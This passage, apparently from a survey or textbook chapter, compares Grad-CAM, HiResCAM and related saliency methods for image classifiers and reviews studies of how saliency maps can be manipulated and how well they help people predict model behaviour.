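Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map, [[1, 1], [0, 0]], and the gradients of the class score with respect to its cells are [[3, −1], [0, 0]]. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get a weight of 0.5, so its map is [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]]. The map marks both top cells equally, although the right one lowers the score. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead gives [[3, −1], [0, 0]], which keeps the difference between the two cells.

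Other networks could produce the same Grad-CAM map from the same feature map:

| Gradients | Effect of the top right cell | Grad-CAM | Cell-by-cell product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[3, −1], [0, 0]] | Lowers the score | [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]] | [[3, −1], [0, 0]] |
| [[2, 0], [0, 0]] | None | [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]] | [[2, 0], [0, 0]] |
| [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | Raises the score | [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]] | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] |

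If each score is a weighted sum of the four cells, all three networks score 2. A viewer who sees only the Grad-CAM map can't tell whether the network used the right cell, ignored it or counted it against the class.

Gradients at empty cells also affect the average. If the two bottom gradients in the first network were −5 instead of 0, the score would still be 2, because the feature map is 0 there. But the mean gradient would fall to −2, and the ReLU would leave the Grad-CAM map blank.

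### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies every cell of every feature map by its own gradient and adds up the products at each position:

H_ij = Σ_k (∂F/∂A^k_ij) · A^k_ij

A ReLU, enlargement and rescaling follow, as in Grad-CAM. The method uses the same gradients, so it takes no extra passes through the network.

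Draelos and Carin proved that the map is faithful for a network in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

F = Σ_k Σ_ij w^k_ij · A^k_ij + b

The gradient at each cell is the weight w^k_ij, so H_ij is exactly what position (i, j) adds to the score, and all the positions together add up to F − b. The proof applies only to maps taken at the last convolutional layer. What it guarantees depends on the rest of the network:

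- ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet have global average pooling before the final layer, so averaging loses nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps.
- If one fully connected layer reads the feature maps without pooling, HiResCAM is exact and Grad-CAM may not be.
- If several fully connected layers follow, as in VGG and AlexNet, neither method has the guarantee.

The proof doesn't extend to several layers, partly because of saturation. If a cell's effect on the score has levelled off, its gradient is 0, so HiResCAM leaves it dark even if it mattered to the score. HiResCAM never marks a cell that the later layers ignore completely, because the gradient there is always 0.

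### Bigger, rounder and less accurate

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object. They altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, because the two methods give identical maps on the standard versions. They measured the distance between each map and the locations the network used. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. HiResCAM's was always 0, which follows from the proof that its maps show exactly the locations the network used. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's maps differ from those locations in trained networks as well as in invented examples.

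Grad-CAM's maps matched the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's, although they were less accurate about which regions the model used. Draelos and Carin measured the match by intersection over union, which divides the area shared by a map and an object's outline by the total area they cover. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 31.8 per cent and HiResCAM 29.1 per cent. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM scored 29.4 per cent and HiResCAM 28.9 per cent.

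Crowd workers also compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs, without knowing which method had made which map. For each of the 20 classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map smoother or rounder, and for 18 they more often judged it more focused on the object. For dogs, 71 per cent of the answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14 per cent called the HiResCAM map bigger. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging puts too much weight on feature maps that happen to cover more of the object.

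So Grad-CAM can score higher on localization because of the error that averaging causes. Draelos and Carin argue against using overlap with an object to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a faithful map need not mark the object. They do, however, judge the network by the overlap of an exact map, and they interpret the low scores as a sign that their networks relied partly on the background. That inference is uncertain, because the overlap is also low when a network uses only a small part of an object, such as a dog's face.

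In two examples from a model that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, the abnormalities were in the lungs. HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly conclude that the model relied on those regions and reject it.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use part of its final feature maps, so part of the correct saliency map was known in advance. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, so that its first fully connected layer took feature maps of 14 by 14 cells as input. They then fixed that layer's weights at 0 for the bottom nine rows of cells and trained the network on ImageNet.

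The remaining five rows still respond to pixels some way below them, because each cell gathers information from a wide area. The researchers traced this back through the layers and found that the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of its area, could not affect any score. The network still classified reasonably well, naming the right class for 66.5 per cent of the validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the zeros.

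The researchers designed two sets of 100 test pictures to make the methods likely to mark the hidden strip. In one set, they joined the upper part of an animal photograph to the bottom of another photograph of the same species. In the other, they used an image generator to stack one animal on top of another of its kind. They then divided the size of the map in the hidden strip by the size of the whole map, where size means the square root of the sum of squared values. The figures below are averages of this ratio, multiplied by 100. An even map would score about 49.

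| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A map with a value of 22.7 has about 5 per cent of its total squared value in the hidden strip, so these figures are not plain shares of the map. Most of that map lies in the region the network could use, but any brightness in the hidden strip is an error.

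Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but they do almost as badly as Grad-CAM. The failing methods all give each feature map a single weight. If a filter responds to fur and the network uses only the fur at the top of the image, the same positive weight also highlights the fur at the bottom. Better gradients don't solve this. Expected Grad-CAM, by Buono and colleagues, averages gradients but still reduces them to one weight per feature map.

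HiResCAM's maps contain zeros where the weights are zero, because zero weights produce zero gradients. But the method makes a different mistake on this network by leaving the bottom 61 per cent of the picture blank, although only 24 per cent is invisible to the network. Pixels in between can affect the score through the cells above them, and enlarging the map cell by cell doesn't show this. The guarantee that Draelos and Carin proved therefore applies to cells in the last layer and doesn't carry over exactly to pixels.

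Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about untrained networks. It covers one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU and pooling, followed by a single layer whose weights for the lower half of the picture are 0. The filters and the other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) is at least

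((V − 20)/√V) · √(h'w'/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

Here h by w is the size of a feature map before pooling, and h' by w' is its size afterwards. The norm ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch that the filters cover at (i, j). The bound is positive wherever that patch is not entirely black, and it is the same whether or not the network can use the patch.

A positive expected value does not mean that Grad-CAM highlights a given cell in every untrained network. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at that cell is negative about half the time, and the ReLU then sets it to 0. The expected value is positive because the sum is positive in the other cases. The researchers acknowledge that their theorem covers only untrained networks with one final layer. The experiment on the trained VGG network is better evidence, but it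 shows only that the error can happen, not how often it happens in networks without a hidden strip.

A related test uses networks trained on logical formulas in which some inputs don't affect the correct answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, report that many saliency methods gave such inputs scores above zero. These results are harder to interpret because a trained network may respond to these inputs anyway, whereas fixing the weights at 0 makes that impossible.

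### The "airliner" image

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report another puzzling result. They started with a photograph of a dog and a cat for which VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40. They then altered the pixels imperceptibly until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" only 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

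The result is also consistent with a less favorable interpretation, that the map depends more on what is in the picture than on what the network decided. A person who saw the clear map of a dog would not guess that the network had almost ruled out a dog. This could happen if the last layer's feature maps still respond to the animals, as in the randomization tests.

The paper's numbers are not enough to settle this, because Grad-CAM starts from the class score before the softmax, not from the probability. A probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ means only that the "airliner" score was about 46 higher than the "boxer" score. If the alteration raised "airliner" to 61 and "boxer" stayed at 15, the network's evidence for a dog did not change, and a map of that evidence should still mark the dog. If the "boxer" score collapsed instead, an unchanged map would be much more suspicious. Rescaling the map would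 also hide a collapse in its values.

Several measurements would help to separate the two readings:

- The "boxer" score and the map's peak before rescaling, for both versions of the photograph, would show whether the map stayed the same while the evidence disappeared.
- Covering the dog in the altered photograph would show whether the "boxer" score still depended on it.
- A map for "airliner", which the paper doesn't show, could be checked directly. Researchers could restore the original pixels one region at a time and see where this lowers the "airliner" score most. If the map marked other regions, it would not be explaining the decision.

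Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derived a formula that connects maps of scores with maps of probabilities. Let E_c be the Grad-CAM map for the score of class c before the ReLU, and p_c the probability of that class. The map for the probability is then

p_c · Σ_k p_k · (E_c − E_k)

Each rival class's map is subtracted in proportion to that rival's probability. For the altered photograph, nearly all the probability belongs to "airliner", so the map for the probability of "boxer" is approximately E_boxer − E_airliner times a tiny factor. Rescaling removes that factor. Whether the dog would stay bright depends on the "airliner" map, which is missing.

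Cai also gives an example without any adversarial change. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, ResNet-18's score map for "tiger cat" highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not. Averaging the gradients can't explain this, because ResNet-18 has global average pooling. Cai calls the score map incorrect, but it may be accurate, since the dog could have raised the "tiger cat" score while raising the "boxer" score more. A map can be faithful to one class's score and still be a poor guide to why the model chose or rejected that class.

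Maps computed from the probability can also fail. When ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the gradients almost vanished and the map missed the animal. To avoid this, Cai computes the map from the sum of the score and the logarithm of the probability.

### The case for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is fast. Cai computed Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 30 minutes, while Score-CAM took more than 32 hours. Grad-CAM maps also usually differ between classes and locate objects well. A map that spreads over the whole object is useful to someone who wants rough object outlines to train another model. Many networks use global average pooling, and the averaging error can't occur at their last layer.

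Cai also gives a theoretical argument for averaging. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish at individual cells, whereas feature maps reliably preserve the picture's layout, so using a single weight per map keeps more of that layout. This is a good reason to expect smoother Grad-CAM maps. But in the example with gradients of 3 and −1, there is no noise to remove, and averaging discards a real difference between two positions.

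Recent applied papers report that Grad-CAM finds pixels that matter. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) deleted pixels from 200 test images and tracked the probability of the predicted sign. The average probability over the whole deletion was 0.081 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 in random order. The paper presents this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. But random order is a weak baseline, because any map that marked the hand would probably do better, even one drawn without the network.

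*AgroVisNet* (2026) tested a classifier of plant diseases by keeping only the parts of each image that the map marked. The network's confidence fell by 41.5 per cent on average with Grad-CAM and by 61.6 per cent with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently. Grad-CAM is clearly better, but the size of its drop suggests that its maps still left out much of what the network needed. Randomizing the network's last layers also made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, which shows only that the maps depend on those layers.

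### Corrected variants since 2025

Removing the averaging step has not reliably improved scores of this kind. In Cai's tests on VGG-16, blacking out everything outside the highlighted regions lowered confidence by 25.07 per cent with HiResCAM, 22.44 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and 20.42 per cent with XGrad-CAM, another method with one weight per feature map. HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply to VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. Its maps also covered less of the picture than those of the other two methods, which put it at a disadvantage because more of the picture was blacked out.

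Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, corrects for interactions between positions. Suppose the later layers multiply two cells, F = a·b, with a = b = 1. The gradient of each is 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell 1, and the total of 2 is twice the score. ShapleyCAM's second-order correction subtracts half from each, which gives the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5. (The standard version of ShapleyCAM then averages its weights as Grad-CAM does, and a variant keeps them separate.)

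In practice the correction made almost no difference. On ResNet-18, the average confidence drop was 18.71 per cent for ShapleyCAM and 18.73 per cent for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the figures were 13.85 and 13.84 per cent. This is probably because these networks only average and take weighted sums after the last convolutional layer, so the class score involves no interactions to correct. The only remaining interactions come from the softmax.

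*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found negligible differences between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a MobileNetV2 that classifies malware from images. Architecture may also explain this result, because MobileNetV2 normally pools each feature map straight after the last convolutional layer. Agreement on such a network doesn't show whether averaging gradients is safe on others.

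Two methods from 2026 depart further from Grad-CAM. *DD-CAM* searches the final layer for a minimal set of units that preserves the model's decision. On networks with nonlinear final layers, it had the lowest average confidence drop of the methods compared, at 16.1 per cent, but it runs more slowly than Grad-CAM. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* reconstructs an image for each class from the network's features. On photographs of birds, it beat the best of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM by about 13 percentage points on insertion and 25 on deletion, but Score-CAM's maps overlapped the birds' outlines better. Both results come from papers promoting the methods they tested, but the second still supports Draelos and Carin's point that the map that best covers an object may not be the one that best predicts the model's behaviour.

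Few researchers have adopted HiResCAM. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) counted 31,032 citations for Grad-CAM and 174 for HiResCAM.

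## Saliency maps changed without changing the prediction

A saliency map can change a great deal while the model's prediction stays the same. Researchers have caused this by adding a constant to every input, altering a single image too slightly for a viewer to notice, or retraining the model. The experiments led to a dispute over whether an unstable map results from a fault in the saliency method or accurately reflects an unstable model.

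### Adding a constant to every input

A picture of a digit can be stored with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that differed only in which version they took as input, and compared their saliency maps.

A unit in the first layer computes w·x + c, where c is an added constant called the bias. If every input changes from x to x + m, changing the bias to c − w·m cancels the shift:

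w·(x + m) + (c − w·m) = w·x + c

The model 3a − 2b has a bias of 0. If we shift both inputs by −1, a second model with the same weights needs a bias of 0 − (−3 + 2) = 1 to give the same output, so it is 3a − 2b + 1. The input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and the first model scores 1 on the original input, as does the second on the shifted one.

| | 3a − 2b at (1, 1) | 3a − 2b + 1 at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
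| Gradient | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (3, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |

The gradient is the same in both models because adding a constant to the input doesn't change it. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by x − x', where x' is the baseline, and this difference is 0 in the second model if the baseline stays at zero. A baseline of zeros is black in the first model but white in the second, where black is −1. Changing the second model's baseline to (−1, −1) restores the original attributions.

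Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in two MNIST networks that both classified 98.3 per cent of digits correctly. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros each gave different maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad's maps differed only when the method it was averaging gave different maps. The test did not include Grad-CAM, but its maps would also stay the same because it uses only values from inside the network, which the shift does not change.

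Shifting the baseline with the data keeps the map from changing. If the input x and the baseline x' both move by m, the difference between them and the gradients along the path stay the same. This also holds for Guided Integrated Gradients, and for shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues tested such shifts without moving the baseline to match. When they added a checkerboard to every picture but kept a uniform baseline, the checks appeared in the maps. Another shift, based on a drawing of a cat and limited to 0.3 per pixel, made a cat appear in the map of a digit.

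This solution requires the user to know how the developer prepared the data. For example, if the developer subtracted the average colour, a software default baseline of zero compares the photograph with a grey image. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data to undo the shift, but say that this would not cover every transformation. They also point out that a person would notice a cat in the saliency map of a digit, but that it is unclear how anyone would catch the same error in a model of sound or language. The test is stronger evidence against leaving the baseline unstated than against Integrated Gradients itself.

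### Small changes to an image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny alterations to a picture that would change its map but not the predicted class. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. Some alterations reduced the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, and others moved the centre of the map as far as possible. In a targeted example, the map of a trailer truck shifted to a cloud above it, but the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

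Even random noise of this size changed the ranking of the pixels. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224-pixel picture would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels. The noise had little effect on the overall shape of the maps, so the low overlap partly reflects small local changes. The deliberate alterations changed the maps much more. Of the three methods, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

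Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made saliency maps match a target of their choice. For each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, they took 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures and altered one picture in each pair until its VGG-16 map resembled the other's. For example, a picture of a dog produced the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The new maps were close to their targets, and the altered pictures to the originals, as measured by structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error.

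*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites both papers as showing that small alterations can change Grad-CAM maps substantially, but neither paper tested Grad-CAM. In a network with global average pooling before its final layer, the Grad-CAM weights for a class score are the same for every picture, so an alteration would have to change the last feature maps to change the Grad-CAM map. This could make Grad-CAM harder to manipulate, but it does not rule manipulation out.

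### Curvature and smoothing

All images with the same class score form a surface, much as all points at one height on a hill form a contour line. The gradient of the score is always perpendicular to this surface. A small step along the surface doesn't change the score, but it can turn the gradient a lot where the surface bends sharply, while barely turning it where the surface is nearly flat.

The network F = 2·ReLU(a + b) + 5·ReLU(a − 2b), used earlier to explain backpropagation, shows this with two inputs:

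| Input | Score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.99, 1) | 5.98 | (2, 2) | (3.98, 2) |
| (1.98, 0.985) | 5.98 | (7, −8) | (13.86, −7.88) |

The second ReLU is off at the first input and on at the second input, so the line of equal scores has a corner between the two inputs. The Integrated Gradients attributions change too, because each straight path from the baseline stays on one side of the corner.

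To analyse this, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes the curve almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β makes the corner gentler. They rescaled each gradient to length 1 and proved that, under mild conditions, the change in this map between two nearby images with the same score is at most

β · C · d

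Here d is the distance between the images along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. As β grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the limit grows without bound.

The proof suggests keeping the original network for predictions but, as a defence, computing the map from a copy that uses softplus activations with β at about 1. For the two inputs above, the gradients then become (4.39, −3.07) and (4.41, −3.12). In the experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps from altered pictures for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Someone who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map directly, although Dombrowski and colleagues found this considerably harder.

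Smoothing also has a drawback, because the smoothed map describes a smoother model, not the original network. In the example, the smoother model gives both inputs a score of about 9.5 instead of 5.98. The smoothed map is close to neither (2, 2) nor (7, −8), so it doesn't show how the original network responds to a very small change to either input.

How easily a saliency map can be changed depends on the number of pixels as well as the model's curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues considered a model that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Changing every input by a small amount ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. If N weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, the change is ε·√N. That is about 388ε for a 224×224 colour picture and about 55ε for a 32×32 one. Consistent with this, saliency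 maps were harder to change for the small CIFAR-10 pictures than for the ImageNet photographs.

### When the path also changes

Published attacks on Guided Integrated Gradients are hard to find. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* notes that the choice of path affects how robust an explanation is. The guided path depends on how the algorithm ranks the gradients, so a small change to the image can change both the gradients and the path.

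In the earlier example of F = ab, the inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) have the same score and nearly the same gradient. But the exact guided path attributes almost the whole score to a at (1, 1.01) and to b at (1.01, 1).

The jump comes from the rule that moves the feature with the smaller gradient first. Rounding the ReLUs would not help, because this surface has no corner. Anchors, which force the path back to the straight line at fixed points, reduce the jump. At (1, 1.01), one anchor reduces a's share of the score from nearly all to about 75 per cent, and 20 anchors reduce it to about 52 per cent. The low stability score that Daroya and colleagues reported for the guided method suggests that it is worth testing how often such near-ties affect the maps of real photographs.

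### Retraining a model to change its maps

A developer can also change the maps by changing the model. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. Instead of fixing the model, the developer retrains it so that its maps hide this reliance from a regulator. The researchers retrained a small network in this way, using layer-wise relevance propagation for the maps, and its accuracy barely changed.

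They then retrained three ImageNet classifiers to change their Grad-CAM maps. One version highlighted the frame of every picture, another lowered the values that were originally highest, and another moved the centre of the map. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 validation images for which the change met the researchers' threshold, and the percentage of the full validation set that each network classified correctly.

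| Retrained to | VGG19, maps changed | VGG19, accuracy | ResNet50, maps changed | ResNet50, accuracy | DenseNet121, maps changed | DenseNet121, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 72.4 | – | 76.1 | – | 74.4 |
| Highlight the frame | 89.2 | 71.5 | 97.3 | 74.2 | 81.8 | 73.7 |
| Lower the old peaks | 96.0 | 72.1 | 99.9 | 74.7 | 98.3 | 73.1 |
| Move the centre | 81.0 | 70.6 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 72.4 |

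Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. The success rates depend on the thresholds. In the last row, for example, a move of at least a tenth of the image's diagonal counted as a success.

Swapping the maps of two objects was less reliable. Heo and colleagues tried to make the "elephant" map highlight the fire engine, and the "fire engine" map highlight the elephant, in pictures that combined the two. This worked for 76 per cent of the elephant maps and 87.5 per cent of the fire engine maps with ResNet50, but almost never with DenseNet121.

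The new Grad-CAM map would be correct if the retrained network used different parts of the picture. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 retrained to lower the peaks of the original map. Disturbing regions of the picture in the original map's order had almost the same effect on the retrained network as on the original one, while following the new map's order had less effect than a random order. This suggests that the retrained network still relied on the old regions and that the new map was wrong. Without this check, the experiment would show only that a different model had a different map. However, the check covered only one network and one kind of retraining, and disturbed pictures have the problems described earlier.

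Averaging gradients probably doesn't explain the result for ResNet50 and DenseNet121, since it loses no information at the grid just before global average pooling. Retraining may instead have moved the evidence to different cells. A cell near the frame can respond to pixels in the middle of the picture, so a map could correctly show which cells contributed to the score and still mislead a viewer about which pixels mattered.

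*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a more general explanation for plain gradients. Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the paper proves that a model can be changed to have any gradient in directions leading out of that part while its predictions inside it stay the same. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, that are equal in all real data. The models a + b, 2a and 3a − b make identical predictions on that data, but their gradients, each correct for its model, are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1).

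SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could make VGG19's SmoothGrad maps visibly highlight the frame only by lowering the model's top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also describes models trained so that their class activation maps highlight the edges of the image.

### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and an altered picture is a different input. Both maps can therefore be correct, and the difference between them comes from the network. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, reports that recent research attributes the problem to vulnerabilities of the network, such as decision boundaries that aren't smooth. The defence is right in the two-ReLU example, because raising b increases the score at the first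 input and lowers it at the second. A map that stayed the same would not show this.

The defence is less convincing for someone who wants to know which part of a photograph led to the answer. The network gave the same answer with almost the same confidence for both pictures of the truck, so it is hard to believe that the truck was the reason in one and a cloud in the other. The gradient may correctly measure the effect of an infinitely small change to the image and still be the wrong quantity for this question.

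Comparisons between methods also suggest that the network alone is not to blame. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeated the targeted attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, using VGG16 for every method, and measured how much of each original map survived. Some methods were more robust than others. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) kept the model unchanged and processed the maps with a statistical test based on medians, which made them considerably more stable while maintaining their measured faithfulness. In the F = ab example, the model does not change abruptly, so the jump in the guided map must come from the method.

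Part of the disagreement is about what stability means. *FAR* (2020) notes that researchers have no agreed definition, though most start from the idea that similar inputs should have similar maps. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that people's expectations also depend on which inputs they consider similar, and that a model may behave abruptly because its task is complex. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares the change in a map with the change in the input, in the model's internal values or in its output. Separating these is useful because a model can produce the same output for two pictures for different internal reasons. If an alteration barely affects the input and output but greatly changes the internal values, a new map may be justified.

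The remedy also depends on whether the model or the explanation method is blamed, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes changing either one. One way to change the model is adversarial training, which adds pictures altered to cause mistakes to the training data. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) shows examples in which this makes gradient maps much more resistant to manipulation. It also makes them sparser, with fewer bright pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a theory of this sparsity for two-layer networks, in which adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values, which tends to push many of them to zero. Under this theory, the sparser map reflects a change in the model itself.

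*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training could make the maps sparser but less stable relative to the model's output. Smoothing the network's feature maps during training restored the stability and kept most of the sparsity and faithfulness. Adversarial training also doesn't stop someone from deliberately retraining a model to change its maps. Heo and colleagues made an adversarially trained ResNet50 produce Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the frame.

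Changing the explanation method can guarantee that parts of a map are stable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a map as a label for each pixel and adds random noise to the input many times to find labels that are stable. It can then certify that individual pixels keep their labels under any change to the image below a certain size. But a map can be stable without being faithful to the model. An edge detector's output barely changes when the picture changes slightly, and doesn't change at all when the model is retrained, because the detector never uses the model.

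## What people learn from saliency maps, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A map that describes a model accurately is useful only if people draw correct conclusions from it. Researchers test this by showing people maps and measuring how well they can then do tasks such as predicting the model's answer for a new picture. The results depend on the task and on how familiar the person is with that kind of input.

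### The two studies in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 43 workers saw maps of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and had to name the one the map depicted. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM therefore beat guided backpropagation by about 17 points, but it beat guessing, which would be right half the time, by only about 11.

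In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from 0 if the two seemed equal to 2 if one seemed clearly better. Workers favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network, by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Neither study used plain Grad-CAM maps. Guided Grad-CAM includes guided backpropagation, and both methods later failed the 2018 randomization tests. Those failures do little to weaken the first result. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for both objects, so the extra correct answers must come from the Grad-CAM part.

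The second result is less certain, because workers already favoured VGG-16 by 1.00 when they saw only guided backpropagation maps. VGG-16's architecture may produce cleaner edges than AlexNet's, regardless of what either network has learned. Showing workers maps from untrained copies of both networks would have tested this.

### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) measured whether maps teach people how a classifier behaves. They collected data from 1,150 people and, after screening, analysed about 240 in each of three experiments. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Maps appeared only with the studied pictures, so nobody could read an answer off a map during the test. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps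 of whatever was visually striking in the picture, computed without the classifier.

The experiments used three classifiers:

- The first labelled animals as huskies or wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape.
- The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

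The scores below divide each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so 1 means that the maps made no difference.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
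| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had studied its maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements, but Integrated Gradients did not. With the leaves, the significant improvements came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The results probably differ because snow fills large areas, which suit Grad-CAM's broad patches, while the veins and edges of a leaf are thin.

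No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If the maps mark the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer still doesn't know how the classifier tells the two kinds apart. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Maps helped less when the regions were more alike.

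That evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. People can learn the rule "snow means wolf" from 15 examples, whereas the network's mistakes with foxes may not follow such a simple rule. But faulty averaging in Grad-CAM can't explain the difference, because the husky classifier (an Inception v1) and ResNet-50 both normally use global average pooling.

In the same study, methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) had also found mixed results with layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps helped people identify some features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting the network's output for new images.

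### When better scores and better performance diverge

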